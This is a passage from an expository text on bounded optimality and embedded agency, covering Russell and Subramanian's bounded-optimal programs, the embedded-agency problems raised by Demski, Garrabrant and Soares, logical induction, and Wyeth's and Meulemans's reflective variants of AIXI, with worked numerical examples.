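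In his online book, Wang also claims that a system with limited resources does not necessarily become like an unlimited one as its resources grow. Game theory provides some support. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. If unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, they defect in every round, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, therefore none in the one before, and so on. Russell and Subramanian's 1995 article *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* cites a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are machines with a fixed number of internal states. As long as that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players can settle on almost complete cooperation. In a long game, their memory could therefore become very large before they had to play like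 unlimited players.

A limited system may still converge to AIXI as its computing resources grow. For a fixed lifetime, a large enough machine could store AIXI's entire policy as a table. But that machine would be far larger than the visible universe, so the convergence would not show what the best agent of a feasible size looks like.

### The best program for a given machine

Simon described simplifications that people seem to use. Russell and Subramanian object that his work did not lead to a general account of what a limited agent ought to do. Their own answer is to ask for the best program instead of the best action. Let M be a machine, L_M the finite set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability of each environment E. U is the value of everything that happens in the environment. A program is bounded-optimal for M if it has the highest expected value:

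```
V(l, M)  =  Σ_E p(E) × U(what happens when M runs l in E)
l_opt    =  argmax over all l in L_M of V(l, M)
```

Time passes in the environment while the program runs. A chess program that calculates the perfect move after its time has run out has lost the game, and V reflects that loss. AIXI's definition maximises over all policies, including those that no program on M could carry out in time. Bounded optimality maximises only over the programs that M can run, and because that set is finite, a bounded-optimal program always exists.

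Russell and Subramanian contrast this with "calculative rationality", which means eventually returning the action that was best when the calculation began. A calculatively rational chess program may take 10^50 times too long to choose its move. AIXItl keeps to fixed limits, but it is not bounded-optimal either, because it runs every admissible policy within those limits even when a different program could get more reward on the same computer.

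The best program for a slow machine may differ from a cut-down version of the program that is best with unlimited computing. The agent in the earlier example can choose L, which gives a certain reward of 4, or R, which has a 1/3 chance of always giving 9 and a 2/3 chance of always giving 0. Suppose it acts for 100 cycles and its machine can examine ten futures before each action. With two actions and three possible rewards, the full tree has 6^100 leaves, or about 10^78. Even a two-cycle search has 36 leaves, so the machine can search only one cycle ahead, which gives six leaves. This search values R at 3 and L at 4, so the agent chooses L every time and gets a total reward of 400.

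The same machine could easily run this program: "Choose R first. If it pays 9, keep choosing R; otherwise, choose L from then on." The program earns 1/3 × 900 + 2/3 × 396 = 564 on average, as much as the full search would. It acts exactly as the unlimited agent would, without any search.

In other cases, the best behaviour itself depends on the machine. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules for choosing an action. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and its action is worth 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then takes the best action found so far. Rule 3 is best with unlimited time, but it finishes before the deadline with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Rule 2 is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The next table extends the example to a slower and a faster machine.

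| Speed of the machine | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| original | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| double | 0.18 | 0.375 | 0.455 |

Each machine has a different best rule, and in every row the best single rule does at least as well as any sequence of rules. Rule 3 gives no action if stopped early, rather than a slightly worse one.

With other deadlines, a sequence of programs can do better than a single program. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that reads postcodes with neural networks. They had 40 networks to choose from, the slower ones were more accurate, and the next letter arrived at a random time. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

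Bounded optimality still depends on the probabilities p(E). Using AIXI's weights for them would bring back all the problems with the choice of universal machine.

### Who pays for finding the program

A bounded-optimal program can exist without anyone being able to find it. The mail sorter is an easy case. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence runs its 40 networks in order of increasing quality, which leaves 2^40 sequences, or about a trillion. Their method finds the best one by building up a table of partial sequences, which takes on the order of a million steps. But even this problem can become hard. They cite John Binder's result that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case if it can only query the probability that the deadline falls before a given time.

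Finding the best program by brute force is infeasible for programs in general. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Its 2^26 bits allow 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Testing each program once would take far more than the 10^120 operations of the visible universe, and measuring a program's strength would take more than one game.

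The exponential-time search has therefore moved from the agent to its designer. This is an improvement because the designer does it only once, can use knowledge of the task, and may accept a good program instead of the best one. But the definition is no more useful for carrying out the search than AIXI's is.

Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult for larger sets of programs, and proposed a weaker version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine k times as fast, its worst-case performance matches that of every other program on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. If the deadline is seven seconds, it needs the result of the eight-second program, which is complete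 after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds at the original speed. The total is always less than four times the true deadline, so k = 4 is enough.

They would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous". But a definition that allows any constant k, however large, has the same weakness as Levin's search and Hutter's asymptotically fastest algorithm.

In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the designer selects a program from L_M, the set of all programs that the machine can run. Wang objects that an intelligent system cannot just select a program from a given set, because it has to put together a new solution for each task under unpredictable time pressure. But the system doesn't make this selection, and L_M includes programs that improvise their solutions, such as Wang's own reasoning system NARS. His objection is stronger against p(E), since a designer who expects unforeseen tasks may have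 no good way to assign probabilities to them.

### An agent smaller than its world

Bounded optimality still treats the agent and the environment as separate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player acts only through the controller, sees only the screen, and has a mind large enough to hold every game that could be running. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials, and can be damaged or changed.

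The main difficulty with size is the memory needed to run an exact simulation. The agent has to store the state of everything it simulates, including its own memory. The length of the world's description is a smaller obstacle, because the laws of physics may fit into a short program, and a program can even contain its own text. Time causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent needs a million steps to choose an action, and does so by simulating the next moments of its world, itself included. The simulation has to reproduce those million steps as well as everything else that happens, so it takes more than a million steps.

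Even with unlimited memory, AIXI could not consider a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. Limiting computation does not solve this problem. An agent that uses Hutter's time-bounded mixture takes at least about 2^l × t steps per cycle, but it considers only programs of at most l bits that finish within t steps. A world that contains this agent will generally take too long to compute to be one of them.

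Demski and Garrabrant point out that many guarantees for Bayesian learners then no longer apply, because the truth is not among the hypotheses. The guarantee on logarithmic loss still holds because it applies to any sequence, but it only compares the mixture with the best program in it, which may predict poorly.

Another problem arises when an agent reasons about its own choice. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. The agent correctly takes the $10 if the search is short, but takes the $5 if the search is long enough.

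An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might look for a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If it found one, it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. In this case more computation makes the agent worse. AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as free inputs to the world, an assumption that an embedded agent cannot rely on.

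Nate Soares has described games that cause trouble for an AIXI-like agent running inside its environment. In one, a trading partner offers goods worth $100 for goods worth $1, but only after inspecting the agent's memory and finding a program that commits it to the trade. AIXItl controls only its outputs, so it cannot change its own program to make this commitment, however large its limits are.

In another of Soares's games, a box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could get all ten by reversing a hash, a function designed to be very hard to invert, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat of so much computing. He argues that AIXI cannot understand the danger because it does not regard itself as running on hardware. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on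 its hardware would learn their effects, as it does with any other action. If it has no such control, the game is unfair.

Wyeth prefers a case in which the world interferes with the agent's decisions. A robot cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in one room flips bits in its memory. Suppose cleaning that room earns a reward of 10, but half the time the radiation makes the robot do something useless and earn 0. Working elsewhere earns 6. Entering the room is worth only 5 on average, so the robot should stay out. But AIXI plans its own actions instead of predicting them. It attributes each failure to the action it took and expects to act properly next time, so it values the room at 10 and keeps going back.

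### Uncertainty about unfinished calculations

An agent with limited time also has to act before it has worked out what its own hypotheses imply. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this kind of ignorance, which researchers call logical uncertainty. For example, the definition of π determines whether the digit at position 10^100 is a 7, so an ideal reasoner assigns that statement a probability of 0 or 1. A person who has not calculated the digit would reasonably assign it 1/10. Demski and Garrabrant list logical uncertainty among the open problems for embedded agents.

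Logical uncertainty also matters for approximating AIXI. Hutter's time-bounded mixture ignores any program that does not finish within t steps, even if it is a correct but slow model of the world. An agent that could handle logical uncertainty might keep such a program and estimate its output.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a computable method for assigning such probabilities. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow process proves more and more theorems, and the reasoner updates its prices every day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader who takes limited risks can make unlimited profits against it.

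Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, where a share pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader can sell it one share at a time, waiting for each digit to become known. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, as mathematicians expect, the trader receives 30 cents per share, pays out 10 cents on average, and gets richer without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. Likewise, it cannot keep pricing a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 70 cents, because a trader could sell both shares for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, for a certain profit of 10 cents.

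Garrabrant and colleagues derive many desirable properties from this one condition, such as learning patterns faster than the underlying process can prove them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the method to predicting other agents. If the statement is "the opponent will cooperate", its price gives the agent a degree of confidence it can use while still looking for a proof.

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, logical inductors are computable. But the condition that defines them limits the traders' running time, not the reasoner's. *Logical Induction* (2016) leaves its algorithm's running time unspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm considers the traders. According to Wyeth, the leading proposals of this kind outperform all polynomial-time methods but take exponential time.

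No computable formula can give, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a date after which the statement's price will stay above that level. If such a formula existed, one could take any statement and search for a proof while also searching for a day after the formula's date on which the price was still too low. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable statement settles below $1, so the second search would succeed for a high enough level. One of the two searches would therefore always end and show whether the statement is provable, which would solve the halting problem. *Logical Induction* proves this limit for every logical inductor, so a faster design could not avoid it.

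### Embedded versions of AIXI

Wyeth, who describes himself as an AIXI enthusiast, no longer thinks AIXI theory can directly address limited computation. An agent with AIXI's computing power never needs a calculator or a scratchpad. He tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but concluded that AIXI's power left nothing interesting to study. He also thinks critics set a very high standard, because a complete theory of limited embedded agents would have to specify something like the best program for every machine, which would amount to solving AI in practice.

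He therefore asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act. He admits that this may produce a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a universe with limited computing power is itself limited. The answer might also depend on whether the agent's computing power or its environment's grows faster as the limits are raised. But some problems, such as radiation that changes an agent's decisions, seem to have little to do with computing power.

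Wyeth's agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts both its own actions and its percepts. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, the uncomputable device that AIQI's guarantee also relies on. The agent is also such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. At the nuclear site, it can learn that it will act uselessly half the time once it enters the room. It can then value the room at 5 and stay out.

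An agent that predicts its own actions may also doubt that it will carry out its plans. Wyeth describes an agent that could swim to a better island but might drown if it stopped swimming. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

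*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, applies a similar construction to several agents, each of which has to predict others that are predicting it. Ordinary AIXI agents can't do this, because no AIXI has another AIXI among its hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, each agent's hypotheses can include the universe that contains all the agents, and their predictions of one another become consistent as they learn.

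An agent that predicts itself and others with one model also acts differently. Suppose two agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting. But if it believes that the other will make the same choice with probability 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting. It cooperates whenever that probability is above 5/7. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view among decision theorists, rejects this reasoning because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other agent to cooperate.

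The Solomonoff prior makes such beliefs easier to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's program has 1,000 bits and an instruction to run it a second time takes 20. Describing a universe with two copies then takes about 1,020 bits, while describing one with two unrelated programs of that length takes 2,000. There are about 2^1,000 possible unrelated programs, so all of these universes together still outweigh the one with copies by about a million to one. But if the two agents then make the same choice in 20 situations where unrelated programs would agree half the time, the odds become about even. If the two programs were instead chosen independently, they would be identical with a probability of only 2^-1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

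Both constructions address self-reference, and the second also handles other agents of the same kind. Neither reduces the computation needed for prediction, since both depend on the uncomputable oracle and the agents still average over all programs, now including those that use the oracle. Wyeth's agent saves some computation in planning, in the same way as Self-AIXI.

Meulemans and colleagues offer their agents as a possible gold standard for systems that learn among other learners, and as a model of current AI agents built on networks that predict actions and percepts together. Training such a network is computationally feasible. But the proof that the agents' predictions become consistent requires their hypotheses to include the true universe. This is impossible to guarantee for a real network because an embedded agent is limited in size.
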